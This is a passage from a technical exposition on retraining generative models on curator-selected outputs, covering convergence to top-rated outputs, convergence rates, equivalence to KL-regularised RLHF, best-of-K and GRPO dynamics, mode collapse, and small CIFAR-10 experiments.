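In every round, the band of outputs whose exp r is below the maximum, but by less than η, has probability at most its initial probability divided by T₀. As η shrinks, this initial probability goes to zero, because every output outside the top set eventually drops out of the band. We can therefore choose η small enough that the band's probability stays negligible in all rounds. The probability of outputs below the band goes to zero because the mean converges, so only the top set remains.

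Ferbach and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a longer argument. They showed that whenever the near-top share grows by some amount, the top set's share grows by at least T₀ times that amount. If the top set's share levelled off below 1, one could choose a near-top band so thin that most of the missing probability lay below it. As that probability moved up, the top set's share would have to grow past the level where it had supposedly stopped.

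The divergence in the opposite order, KL(pₜ||p*), is infinite in every round because p* assigns A zero probability. Total variation distance is finite and equals 1 − Tₜ, which is 0.09 for the toy model after five rounds.

### What the limit keeps from the initial model

When outputs tie for the highest rating, the final model keeps their relative probabilities from the initial model. If the initial model produced C with probability 0.09 and D with probability 0.01, and the curator liked both equally, the final model would produce C nine times out of ten. Any imbalance among the tied outputs therefore remains, including imbalances that came from the original training data and that no curator endorsed.

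The outcome also depends on which pictures the initial model can produce. Selection cannot create a picture with zero initial probability, but a picture with a tiny positive probability can become the only output. Suppose a picture E has exp r = 100 and starts at one in a billion. In the large-pool limit, its odds against C grow by a factor of 25 per round, and E overtakes C in the sixth round. Pools of four can at most quadruple its share each round, so E would need at least 15 rounds to reach half of the output, but the exact loop would still end at "always E". The final model therefore depends on whether E's initial probability was zero or one in a billion, which nobody could tell from ordinary samples.

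### Noisy raters

The result also holds when raters are inconsistent or disagree. This is the main extension in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. Its Theorem 4.3 gives the same limit, but replaces exp r(x) with the average utility Q(x) and defines the top set as the outputs with the highest Q. For finite pools, the result again requires the noise to have the same distribution for every output, so the top set is the same as under the noiseless reward.

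In the large-pool limit, noise that differs between outputs can change which output wins. If raters are split over B, as in the earlier example, and a separate rater scores each candidate, the loop ends at "always B" even though C has the higher average reward.

Lemma 2.2 no longer applies to noisy choices from a finite pool, so the proof needs another way to show that the mean converges. It uses the weights of the top set again. Each hₜ is at least 1 and their product is at most 1/T₀, so hₜ must tend to 1. But a low mean reward would hold hₜ above 1. Without noise, for example,

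hₜ ≥ K / (1 + (K − 1) μₜ),

where μₜ is the mean of exp r divided by exp r*. In the first round of the toy loop with K = 2, μ is 0.4 and the bound is 1.43, close to the actual weight of 1.46. As hₜ approaches 1, μₜ has to approach 1 as well. A similar bound holds with noise. This proof is shorter than the original, but it assumes from the start that the top set has positive probability, while Ferbach and colleagues need that only for the last step.

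### How fast the loop converges

Suppose every output outside the top set has a reward at least Δ > 0 below r*. After t large-pool rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t r(x)), so the probability of each output outside the top set has fallen by a factor of at least exp(Δt) relative to that of the top set. Each round therefore multiplies the odds against the top set, (1 − Tₜ)/Tₜ, by at most exp(−Δ).

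In the toy model Δ is log 2, so the odds against C should at least halve each round. They go from 9 to 3, 1.13, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.10. The odds fall by more than half in the early rounds because A, whose reward is further from the top, is still disappearing. Since −log Tₜ never exceeds the odds, the KL divergence also shrinks at a geometric rate.

For a finite pool, the bound that Wei and colleagues proved on the ratio of two curation weights applies in every round. Each round therefore multiplies the odds against the top set by at most λ = 1 − (1 − exp(−Δ)) (K − 1)/(R + K − 1), where R is again the ratio of the largest exp r to the smallest. For the toy model, λ is 0.9 with K = 2, 0.79 with K = 4, and 0.5 in the large-pool limit. C's share is therefore guaranteed to rise from 10 to 99 per cent within 65 rounds for pools of two and within 10 rounds for very large pools, though it actually takes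 17 and 9 rounds.

The bound for small pools is loose because it covers the worst possible opponents. As long as most pools are full of A, both B and C win easily, and selection hardly separates them. In the first round with K = 2, B's weight is 0.80 times C's. Later, B mostly competes against C itself, and the ratio falls towards

K exp(−Δ) / (exp(−Δ) + K − 1),

which is 0.67 for K = 2 and 0.57 for K = 4. Small pools thus distinguish the best from the second-best mainly after the bad outputs have gone.

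The same effect makes the guarantee very weak for decisive curators. Wei and colleagues use rewards between −1 and 1 multiplied by a sharpness τ, so R can be as large as exp(2τ). With τ = 5, that is about 22,000, and for pools of four, λ is above 0.9998 regardless of the gap. A curator this sharp would actually eliminate the worst outputs within a few rounds. The better ones would then compete with each other, and the odds would fall quickly.

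Small reward gaps slow the loop down. If C beats D by only 0.001 in reward, D's odds against C take about 693 large-pool rounds to halve. D disappears in the limit, but for any realistic number of rounds the two pictures behave as if they were tied. Still drawing D lowers the mean reward by at most 0.001, so the mean reward can be practically at its maximum long before the distribution is close to p*.

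### A Gaussian start with a quadratic reward

With a continuous reward there is often no gap at all. Let the initial model be the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be

r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2,

so the curator likes numbers close to 2. After t large-pool rounds the density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2 − t(x − 2)²/2).

Completing the square shows that this is also a normal distribution, with mean 2t/(1 + t) and variance 1/(1 + t). After 9 rounds the mean is 1.8 and the variance is 0.1; after 99 rounds they are 1.98 and 0.01. The variance shrinks like 1/t, which is slower than in the toy model, where the probability outside the top set eventually halves every round. The expected reward is 2.5 below its maximum at the start, 0.07 below after 9 rounds and 0.005 below after 99.

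Convergence is slower with more dimensions. If an output consists of d independent numbers and the reward is the sum of one such term for each, the total shortfall is about d/(2t) when t is large.

Smaller pools also slow the loop, by a factor that is easy to estimate. When all candidates have nearly equal rewards, the curation weight is approximately

H(x) ≈ 1 + ((K − 1)/K) (r(x) − average r).

A late round with a pool of K has about (K − 1)/K of the effect of a round with a large pool. So with pools of two, the variance after t rounds should be about 2/t instead of 1/t when t is large.

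The top set here is the single point 2, which has probability zero under every one of these normal distributions. Theorem 2.1 does not apply, because T₀ is zero and p* would require dividing by it. Total variation distance cannot show convergence to 2 either. The distance between pₜ and a model that always outputs 2 is 1 in every round, because pₜ gives the exact value 2 probability 0 and the other model gives it probability 1.

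The model nevertheless concentrates around 2. The probability of an output within 0.1 of it is 1 per cent at the start, 67 per cent after 99 rounds and 99.8 per cent after 999. The result about the mean still applies, since it needs only outputs arbitrarily close to the maximum, but the stronger claim about KL divergence fails. The model converges only weakly, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function under pₜ approaches that function's value at 2.

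### Earlier proofs for the same kind of update

Weak convergence is also the form of an earlier theorem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, studied a method that records the actions of the current policy, weights each one by the total reward that followed, and fits the next policy to the weighted record by maximum likelihood. They showed that an exact fit gives

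new probability of an action = old probability × expected return of the action / average expected return,

where the return is the sum of present and discounted future rewards. If the task consists of a single choice, the return is just the reward of that choice. With exp r as the reward, this is the large-pool update of the retraining loop.

Such methods were already known to improve the policy in every round, but whether they reach the best policy or get stuck was an open question. Štrupl and colleagues proved that the methods do reach the best policy if the possible situations and actions form closed and bounded sets, rewards are positive and continuous, and the initial policy gives every action positive, continuously varying probability. They also assumed that each policy is fitted exactly and that expected returns are known exactly. The improvement depends on the variance of the expected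 return across actions, much as improvement in the retraining loop depends on a variance.

To handle best actions that have probability zero, the proof treats the whole set of best actions as one point and shows that the probability of any neighbourhood of it tends to 1. The convergence rates match those in the two examples above. With finitely many situations and actions, convergence is geometric, and in at least one such case it is no faster. With continuous actions, it can be slower than geometric.

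Their theorem deliberately excludes exponential transformations of the reward, which practitioners often used to make rewards positive. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.67. If each reward r is replaced with 3 to the power r, the first action averages 3 and the second 3.67, so the second now ranks higher. B wins among divided raters for the same reason, because the retraining loop also maximises the average of an exponential. A reinforcement learning researcher can avoid the problem by choosing another transformation, but in the loop the exponential comes from the way the curator chooses.

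Estimation of distribution algorithms, an older line of work, search for the best solution to a problem by drawing candidates from a distribution, selecting good ones as parents, fitting a new distribution to the parents and repeating. Zhang and Mühlenbein proved in *On the convergence of a class of estimation of distribution algorithms* (2004) that if the new candidates follow the distribution of the parents exactly, the algorithm converges to the global optimum under three widely used selection schemes. This condition is the same as the exact-retraining assumption. *An Introduction to Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) describes the result as covering continuous domains.

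Ferbach and colleagues cite neither of these papers, so convergence to the best outputs for very large pools may appear newer than it was. Their main addition is the curator, who sees only K candidates, chooses among them with some randomness, and passes on the picks without numerical rewards. They proved convergence for every K under this rule. They also identified the exact limit, whereas convergence to a set of best actions does not determine how probability is divided among them.

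The older field also studied inexact fits. One algorithm in the *Introduction* fits a single normal distribution to the selected candidates in every round. If half the picks were near −3 and half near 3, exact retraining would keep both clusters, but this algorithm would centre the new distribution on 0, where the curator had picked nothing.

A limited model can even reverse the outcome. Suppose pictures have two features, each present or absent. The curator rates pictures with both features highest (exp r = 4), then pictures with neither (3), and pictures with only one lowest (1). The initial model includes each feature independently with probability 0.3, so 9 per cent of its pictures have both. Under exact retraining with very large pools, pictures with both features overtake those with neither in the sixth round and eventually make up all of the output.

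Now suppose the model family treats the two features as independent, so retraining can only match how often each occurs among the picks. Having one feature then hurts an output's chance of being picked, because the other is usually missing. Each feature's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.13 in the first three rounds, and the loop ends with neither feature. City University of Hong Kong's *Theory of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, a page of abstracts of Qingfu Zhang's papers, reports a general form of this failure. When the better of two candidates always becomes a parent, an algorithm that models each variable separately can get trapped at any local optimum. For objectives that are sums of simpler parts, an algorithm that also models the right dependences between variables has the global optimum as its only stable end point.

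The average reward can't be used to detect this problem, because it can rise while better outputs disappear. In the example with two features, the mean of exp r rises from 2.25 to 2.31 after the first round and 2.41 after the second, and it approaches 3, while the pictures for which exp r is 4 disappear.

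## How the loop relates to KL-regularised RLHF

RLHF also uses people's choices to make a model's outputs better liked, but by a different method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. When developers train the language model on this reward, they penalise it for moving away from its starting point, because the reward model learned from the initial model's answers and may misjudge very different ones.

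### The RLHF objective and its solution

In symbols, RLHF looks for the model p that maximises

E_p[r] − β KL(p||p₀),

where E_p is the average over outputs of p, and the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the initial model p₀. One can find the best p by putting both terms under a single average:

E_p[r] − β KL(p||p₀) = −β E_p[log(p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)))].

The denominator p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) sums to Z, the average of exp(r/β) under p₀. Dividing it by Z gives a probability distribution,

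p_β(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(p||p_β).

Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p_β and negative otherwise. The solution is therefore p_β, an exponential tilt of the initial model. Any other model p falls short of the maximum by β KL(p||p_β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same solution by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

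In the toy model with initial probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, setting β to 1/3 makes exp(r/β) equal to 1, 8 and 64. Z is then 9.4, and the solution is (0.064, 0.255, 0.681), with an objective value of 0.747. A model that always outputs C has a higher mean reward, but subtracting a third of its KL divergence of 2.30 leaves an objective value of 0.619. The initial model has no KL penalty and scores 0.347.

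### Why t rounds correspond to β = 1/t

After t rounds with large pools, pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the RLHF solution with β = 1/t. The model just computed for β = 1/3 is therefore the same as the toy model after three rounds.

They call the connection surprising because the loop only maximises the likelihood of selected data and never optimises a reward directly. A result that Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* explains it. If training examples come from a distribution q and each has a weight w, maximum likelihood fits the distribution proportional to q times w. With examples from p₀ and weights proportional to exp(r/β), the fit is exactly the RLHF solution. The retraining loop has no explicit weights, but selection from large pools has the same effect because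 it makes each output's share of the selected data proportional to p(x) exp r(x).

Each single round also solves an RLHF problem. If one sets β to 1 and measures the penalty from the current model instead of the initial one, the objective is

E_p[r] − KL(p||pₜ),

and its solution is pₜ exp r, rescaled, which is pₜ₊₁. The current model acts as an anchor that moves after every round. Mirror descent is the name in optimisation theory for repeated steps of this kind, each of which improves the objective but pays for distance from the current point.

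The price of leaving the current model is the same in every round, yet the total penalty weakens, because the anchor already includes the rewards of earlier rounds. Substituting the formula for pₜ gives

KL(p||pₜ) = KL(p||p₀) − t E_p[r] + constant,

so the objective of the next round equals

(t + 1) E_p[r] − KL(p||p₀) − constant.

Dividing by t + 1 turns this into the original RLHF objective with β = 1/(t + 1). As t increases, the weight on the KL divergence from the initial model falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

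| Rounds | Equivalent β | Mean reward | KL from previous model | KL from initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.347 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.897 | 0.143 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.121 | 0.104 | 1.122 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1.252 | 0.059 | 1.575 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.320 | 0.030 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1.384 | 0.001 | 2.279 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 2.303 |

Each round moves the toy model by at most 0.15 in KL divergence, but the total approaches log 10, or about 2.30. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would see small changes that soon shrank, and could miss how far the model had moved overall.

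The equivalence also gives a quick bound on the mean reward. After t rounds the model is optimal for β = 1/t, so it scores at least as well on that objective as p*, the initial model restricted to the top set. The mean reward of p* is r*, and its KL divergence from p₀ is log(1/T₀), where T₀ is the initial probability of the top set. It follows that

r* − E_pₜ[r] ≤ log(1/T₀) / t.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for language models, averaged over prompts. For the toy model, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.46 after five rounds, while the actual shortfall is 0.07. The bound holds however small the reward differences are, whereas the geometric rates require a clear gap below r*. If the best outputs initially made up one in a billion, 208 large-pool rounds would be enough to bring the mean reward within 0.1 of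 its maximum.

### Stopping early and rescaling the reward

Stopping the loop after t rounds amounts to choosing β = 1/t, so early stopping regularises the model in the same way as a KL penalty. Because the stopped model maximises the objective for that β, no model with the same or a smaller KL divergence from p₀ has a higher mean reward. After three rounds (β = 1/3), for example, the mean reward is 1.121 and the KL divergence is 1.12. Mixing the initial model with "always C" can give the same mean reward, but with a KL divergence of 1.26.

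Each extra unit of reward requires more KL divergence as the loop continues. If t varies continuously, the mean reward grows at the rate Var(r) and the KL divergence at the rate t Var(r), so at time t an extra unit of reward comes with t units of divergence. In the toy model, the first round raises the mean reward by 0.26 and the divergence by 0.14, while the fifth raises the mean reward by only 0.07 and the divergence by 0.30.

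The equivalent β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by c gives p₀ exp(c t r), which is the solution for the original reward with β = 1/(ct). A curator whose rewards are twice as large therefore needs half as many rounds to reach the same model. A reward model fitted to the curator's pairwise choices would recover r up to an additive constant, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale. One large-pool round would then correspond to β = 1, so a KL coefficient of 0.1 would correspond to ten rounds and one of 0.001 to a thousand. Practitioners also use rewards on other scales, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the coefficient then does not translate directly into a number of rounds.

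### Where the equivalence ends

The equivalence requires very large pools, a fixed reward and exact retraining.

With finite pools, no choice of β reproduces the retrained model. After one round with pairs, the toy model's odds of B against A rise by a factor of 1.39. C's reward exceeds A's by twice as much as B's does, so an exponential tilt with this effect on B would raise the odds of C against A by 1.39², or 1.93. The actual factor is 1.74. The curation weight also changes from round to round, so the result has no formula as simple as p₀ exp(t r) and must be calculated one round at a time.

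The loss of efficiency can still be small. After three rounds with pairs, the toy model's probabilities are (0.299, 0.417, 0.284), with a mean reward of 0.683 and a KL divergence of 0.226 from the start. The RLHF solution at the same KL divergence has β of about 0.79 and a mean reward of 0.685, so the loop with pairs is slower but almost as efficient.

The difference is much larger for rare outputs that the curator rates very highly, because each round of the loop can multiply an output's probability by at most K, and RLHF has no such limit. RLHF with β = 1/3 would make picture E, which has exp r = 100 and a starting probability of one in a billion, about 106,000 times as probable. Three rounds with pools of four could make it at most 64 times as probable.

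If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add up. The loop then solves the RLHF problem for the average of the past rewards, which may differ from what the curator likes now.

Other ways of training on selected outputs have different targets. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a model is equally likely to produce either of two answers, whose rewards are 1 and 0. RLHF with β = 1 gives the better answer a probability of 0.73. Weighting each answer by its raw reward gives the better answer a probability of 1 after a single round, even with unlimited data. Shu and colleagues show that methods such as STaR and ReST, which keep only the answers that pass a check or a score threshold, also have targets that differ from RLHF's.

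When the model cannot represent the exact solution, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects the result. Retraining minimises KL(q||p), where q is the distribution of the picks, whereas RLHF minimises KL(p||p_β). If the ideal distribution has two narrow clusters and the model can only produce a single normal distribution, retraining by maximum likelihood centres the model between them, as in the earlier example. RLHF centres it on one cluster, because its objective heavily penalises outputs that are very unlikely under the ideal distribution.

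*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this effect can cause a collapse when β is small, because any advantage in the share of valid outputs then outweighs closeness to the initial model. If the most reliable models in a limited family produce only a few different valid outputs, RLHF moves towards them, although the ideal solution would keep the initial model's variety among valid outputs.

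Huang and colleagues prove that the mean reward still converges nearly as fast with small errors in each step as it would without them, provided every new model is close enough to its target in KL divergence. In the toy model, for ten large-pool rounds, each new model would have to be within a KL divergence of about 0.000005 of its target, and the theorem would then guarantee a mean reward within 0.30 of the maximum. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so less accurate training could also succeed.

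### A curator who always picks the best candidate

Unlike the Luce rule, best-of-K sampling always picks the candidate with the highest reward. Practitioners also use it to improve a language model's answers without retraining. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of x. The best of K candidates has a reward no higher than that of x only if all K do, which happens with probability F(x)^K. In the toy model, a best-of-two round gives A with probability 0.6² = 0.36, B with probability 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.45, and C with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

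Each round of retraining on the best of K samples raises the model's cumulative reward distribution to the power K. If that distribution starts as F, after t rounds it is F raised to the power K^t, so t rounds of best-of-K give the same model as one round of best-of-K^t on the original model's samples. *BOND* (2024) uses this identity to train language models. It repeatedly trains a model to imitate the best of two or a few of its own answers, so that it eventually imitates the best of a very large number of the original model's answers.

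The table compares the results of three rounds for different curators.

| Curator and pool | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce rule, pairs | 0.299 | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.683 | 0.226 |
| Luce rule, large-pool limit | 0.064 | 0.255 | 0.681 | 1.121 | 1.122 |
| Best of 2 | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.570 | 1.076 | 1.064 |
| Best of 4 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.385 | 2.292 |

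As the pool grows, the Luce curator's effect on the model approaches an exponential tilt with β = 1. The effect has no such limit when the curator always picks the best candidate, and a large enough pool then puts almost all of the model's probability on the top set in a single round.

Always picking the best uses only the ranking of the outputs. If the curator's reward for C were much larger, or only slightly above that of B, the probabilities under best-of-K would stay the same. Best-of-K also solves an RLHF problem of its own. When every single output is very improbable and no rewards tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of x by approximately

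n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n − 1) log F(x)).

The best-of-n distribution is the RLHF solution with log F(x) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). With n = K^t, β shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds t, rather than as 1/t. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a related result that best-of-n approximately maximises a win rate (the chance of beating another answer) minus a KL penalty.

Researchers long treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

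This matters for repeated selection because n = K^t grows quickly. After three rounds of best-of-four, n is 64 and the formula gives 3.17 for the toy model, but the actual divergence is 2.29 and cannot exceed log 10. The formula is more accurate for models with many possible outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a trillion, the error after five rounds of best-of-four is at most about 0.000002.

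### What each method needs to know

The loop needs only the selected samples. Ferbach and colleagues stress that it does not require computing the probability p(x) of an output.

RLHF needs a reward model to score new outputs, including poor ones. To apply the penalty, it also needs the probabilities that the current and initial models give to those outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by rearranging the RLHF solution:

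r(x) = β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z.

Inserting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the constant cancel, so the probability that an annotator prefers x to y becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))))).

DPO adjusts p to make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. It therefore needs both the preferred and the rejected answer, and the probability of each under the model being trained and under the reference model.

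The loop is simpler than RLHF, but every round needs new outputs and new selections from large pools. Reaching the equivalent of β = 1/10 takes ten rounds, whereas an RLHF developer can use one set of comparisons to train models with several values of β. The loop can also run without anyone having chosen a β. For example, people who train on popular images from the web may not know how many rounds of generation and selection those images have already been through.

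### Moving anchors within RLHF

Some developers now update the reference model during RLHF, which makes their methods similar to the retraining loop. In iterative DPO, the model from one round becomes the reference for the next. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, with exact optimisation, each round reduces the KL divergence from the optimal model to the current one by at least the divergence of the new model from the old. In the toy model, the optimal model is "always C", and the first large-pool round reduces the divergence from 2.30 to 1.39, a much larger drop than the guaranteed 0.14.

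*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared a moving reference with a fixed one for training models to solve mathematics problems. The moving reference produced a much more accurate model, but the diversity of its solutions fell rapidly. The theory predicts both effects, since a moving reference weakens the total penalty. The experiment does not show that a moving reference would outperform a fixed one with a correspondingly smaller β.

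A moving reference also preserves mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that noisy preferences in one round bias the reference for the next, and that these errors can build up. In the exact loop, an error e(x) in a single round's reward leaves pₜ proportional to p₀ exp(t r + e). The correct reward term, t r, eventually outweighs e, but an error that recurs in every round adds up to t e, which grows at the same rate as t r.

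*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) keeps both anchors. With a weight w on the initial model, its target for the next round is proportional to

p₀(x)^w pₜ(x)^(1−w) exp(A(x)/β),

where A(x), the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the same for all answers to a prompt, the exact update does not run to the top set. It converges to the RLHF solution with coefficient wβ. With w = 0.25 and β = 1, for example, it would stop at the model that the ordinary loop reaches after four rounds. Mixing fixed reference data into the training set also pulls the model back towards its start, but it averages probabilities instead of their logarithms, so the result is different.

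The way gradient training works provides another, practical argument for moving the anchor. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, a basic method that makes answers more or less likely in small steps according to their rewards. In one case they construct, the initial model gives a best answer at least once in six draws on average, yet training makes that answer extremely rare before it can recover, even though the average reward rises throughout. The number of steps needed for recovery grows exponentially with the required accuracy. A KL penalty towards the initial model does not prevent this slowdown, because the penalty must be weak for the model to improve enough.

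The problem arises because a REINFORCE step changes the log-weight of each output in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. In the toy model, this product is 0.3 × 0.35 for B and 0.1 × 1.04 for C, so both are about 0.10. The first step therefore favours B and C about equally, and if C were any rarer, B would gain more. A large-pool round, by contrast, raises the log-weight of C by twice as much as that of B, however rare C is. Huang and colleagues prove that strong regularisation with repeated updates of the reference avoids the collapse, because each update then stays close to the exact tilt.

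Ackermann and colleagues report that, in their experiments, resetting the reference also produced models whose outputs the reward model scored more accurately, and improved performance on TL;DR, a task of summarising online posts. With exact optimisation, resets and a smaller fixed β can reach the same model, so any advantage of one over the other must come from the path training takes when optimisation is inexact.

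### Success amplification under GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, when the checker makes no errors, training on these rewards moves probability from below-average to above-average answers, following a form of the replicator dynamics.

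Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived how the probability of a correct answer changes when the reference stays fixed. If the previous model succeeds with probability s, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(s(1 − s)). After standardisation, the rewards of correct and wrong answers therefore differ by 1/√(s(1 − s)). The exact solution tilts the initial model by this difference, so

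new odds of success = initial odds × exp(1 / (β √(s(1 − s)))).

The full formula adds a small constant under the root to prevent division by zero. With an initial success rate of 20 per cent and β = 2, the rate is 46.6 per cent after one round, 40.5 after two and 40.9 after three, where it settles.

At this point GRPO has the same solution as RLHF with the original rewards of 1 and 0 and a coefficient of about 0.98. Standardising the rewards has roughly halved the effective β. The probability of success stays below 1 because every round tilts the initial model. If each round tilted the previous model instead, the odds of success would grow by a factor of at least about exp(2/β) per round, and the probability of success would approach 1.

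Mroueh proved that every fixed point of this process has a higher success rate than the initial model if that model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the initial model is never right, the success rate stays at zero, just as selection in the retraining loop cannot add an output that the model never generates. The process can have several fixed points, and it converges to a particular one only if β is suitable and the starting success rate is close enough to that point.

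On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, GRPO raised a small language model's average success rate from 21 to 37.5 per cent in one pass through the training data. Questions that the initial model never answered correctly hardly improved, as predicted. But at the experiment's setting of β = 0.1, the exact formula predicts almost certain success on any question that the initial model answers correctly at least 2 per cent of the time. The trained model was still far from that, so the result supports the predicted direction of change more than the predicted success rates.

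### RLHF solutions are also narrow when β is small

The loop's concentration on a few outputs might look like a defect of training on synthetic data, but RLHF has the same tendency. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio of two outputs in the RLHF solution:

p_β(x)/p_β(y) = (p₀(x)/p₀(y)) exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

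A small difference in reward becomes an exponentially large difference in probability. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the ratio of one output's probability to another's by about 22,000. If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value for every β, so a correct answer that was rare compared with other correct answers stays rare. Training can therefore produce a narrow model even when it reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

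*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same solution. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because, if the initial model gives every output a positive probability, so does p_β for any β above zero. This is true only in the sense that no output's probability falls to zero. After ten large-pool rounds, the equivalent of β = 0.1, the toy model produces A only about six times in a million draws, which for users is hardly different from never producing it.

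As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that good outputs become equally likely in the solution. If the curator likes C and D equally but C starts out nine times as likely as D, adding log 9 to D's reward makes them equally likely when β = 1. In experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this kind of adjustment increased diversity without lowering quality.

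A retraining loop could not reuse the same bonus in every round, because C and D would be equally likely after the first large-pool round, but D would be nine times as likely as C after the second. The curator would have to recalculate the bonus from the current model each round, which requires output probabilities that the loop does not otherwise need.

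## Tests on trained models, and what finite samples change

The theorems describe whole probability distributions, but a real network trains on a finite set of selected outputs and fits them imperfectly. Ferbach and colleagues ran small experiments to see whether trained networks still behave as predicted. In each experiment, a formula or a classifier computed the reward, and a program selected outputs according to the Luce rule.

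### Points in the plane

The first two experiments used points in the plane. In one, the points formed eight clusters, and the reward favoured points near the centre of one cluster. In the other, they formed two interlocking crescents, a standard test set called two moons, and the reward was proportional to the probability that a small classifier assigned to one crescent. The generator was a diffusion model with two hidden layers of 128 units. It trained first on 5,000 original points. In each later round it generated 10,000 points, the curator compared them in pairs, and the 5,000 winners became the next training set. After five rounds, the model had collapsed onto the rewarded cluster in the first experiment and the rewarded crescent in the second.

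Five rounds is about what the theory predicts. The reward in the cluster experiment fell by 10 for each unit of distance, so the curator almost always picked the closer point in a pair. If the curator always picks a point from the rewarded cluster when a pair contains one, that cluster's share rises from 12.5 per cent to 23, 41, 66, 88 and 99 per cent over the five rounds.

### Airplanes from CIFAR-10

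The larger experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The generator, a flow model that gradually transforms random noise into a picture, first trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round it generated 50,000 new images, and the curator kept 2,500 of them. Ferbach and colleagues do not state the pool size K for these runs. If each image entered exactly one pool, as seems likely from the numbers in the toy experiments, K was 20.

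The rewards came from VGG11, an image classifier that labels 92.39 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In the first run, the reward was five times the probability the classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to airplanes.

The share of airplanes rose, as the theorem predicts, but apparently more slowly. If the classifier were always certain, exp r would be 148 for airplanes and 1 for everything else. With exact retraining and pools of 20, the share would then rise from 10 to 82 per cent in one round and exceed 99 per cent in the next. Even with pools of two, it would reach 96 per cent after five rounds. In the experiment, the share reached its maximum only towards the end of the run. Less certain classifications would slow the rise, as would training that moves the network only part of the way to the selected distribution.

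Falahati and colleagues repeated this set-up as a baseline for their work on several preferences. With a single preference, the entropy of the classes fell to 0.032, compared with a maximum of 2.303 for ten equally common classes. If only two classes remained, this would mean that about 99.5 per cent of the images belonged to one of them. The images within each class were also much more alike than in the run with two equally weighted preferences. This is consistent with the theorem if the classifier scores some airplanes slightly higher than others, but errors in retraining could also have reduced the variety.

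### Bias from a reward that names no class

In another run, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence, the probability it gave to its most likely class. The average reward rose again, and the class shares became more and more unequal, although the reward did not explicitly favour any class.

This happens because some classes are easier to classify than others. Suppose the classifier gave every truck a confidence of 0.99 and every cat 0.95. The experiment's reward was 15 times the confidence, so a truck's reward would be 0.6 higher than a cat's. In the large-pool limit, each round would multiply the odds of a truck against a cat by 1.8, and ten rounds would multiply them by about 400.

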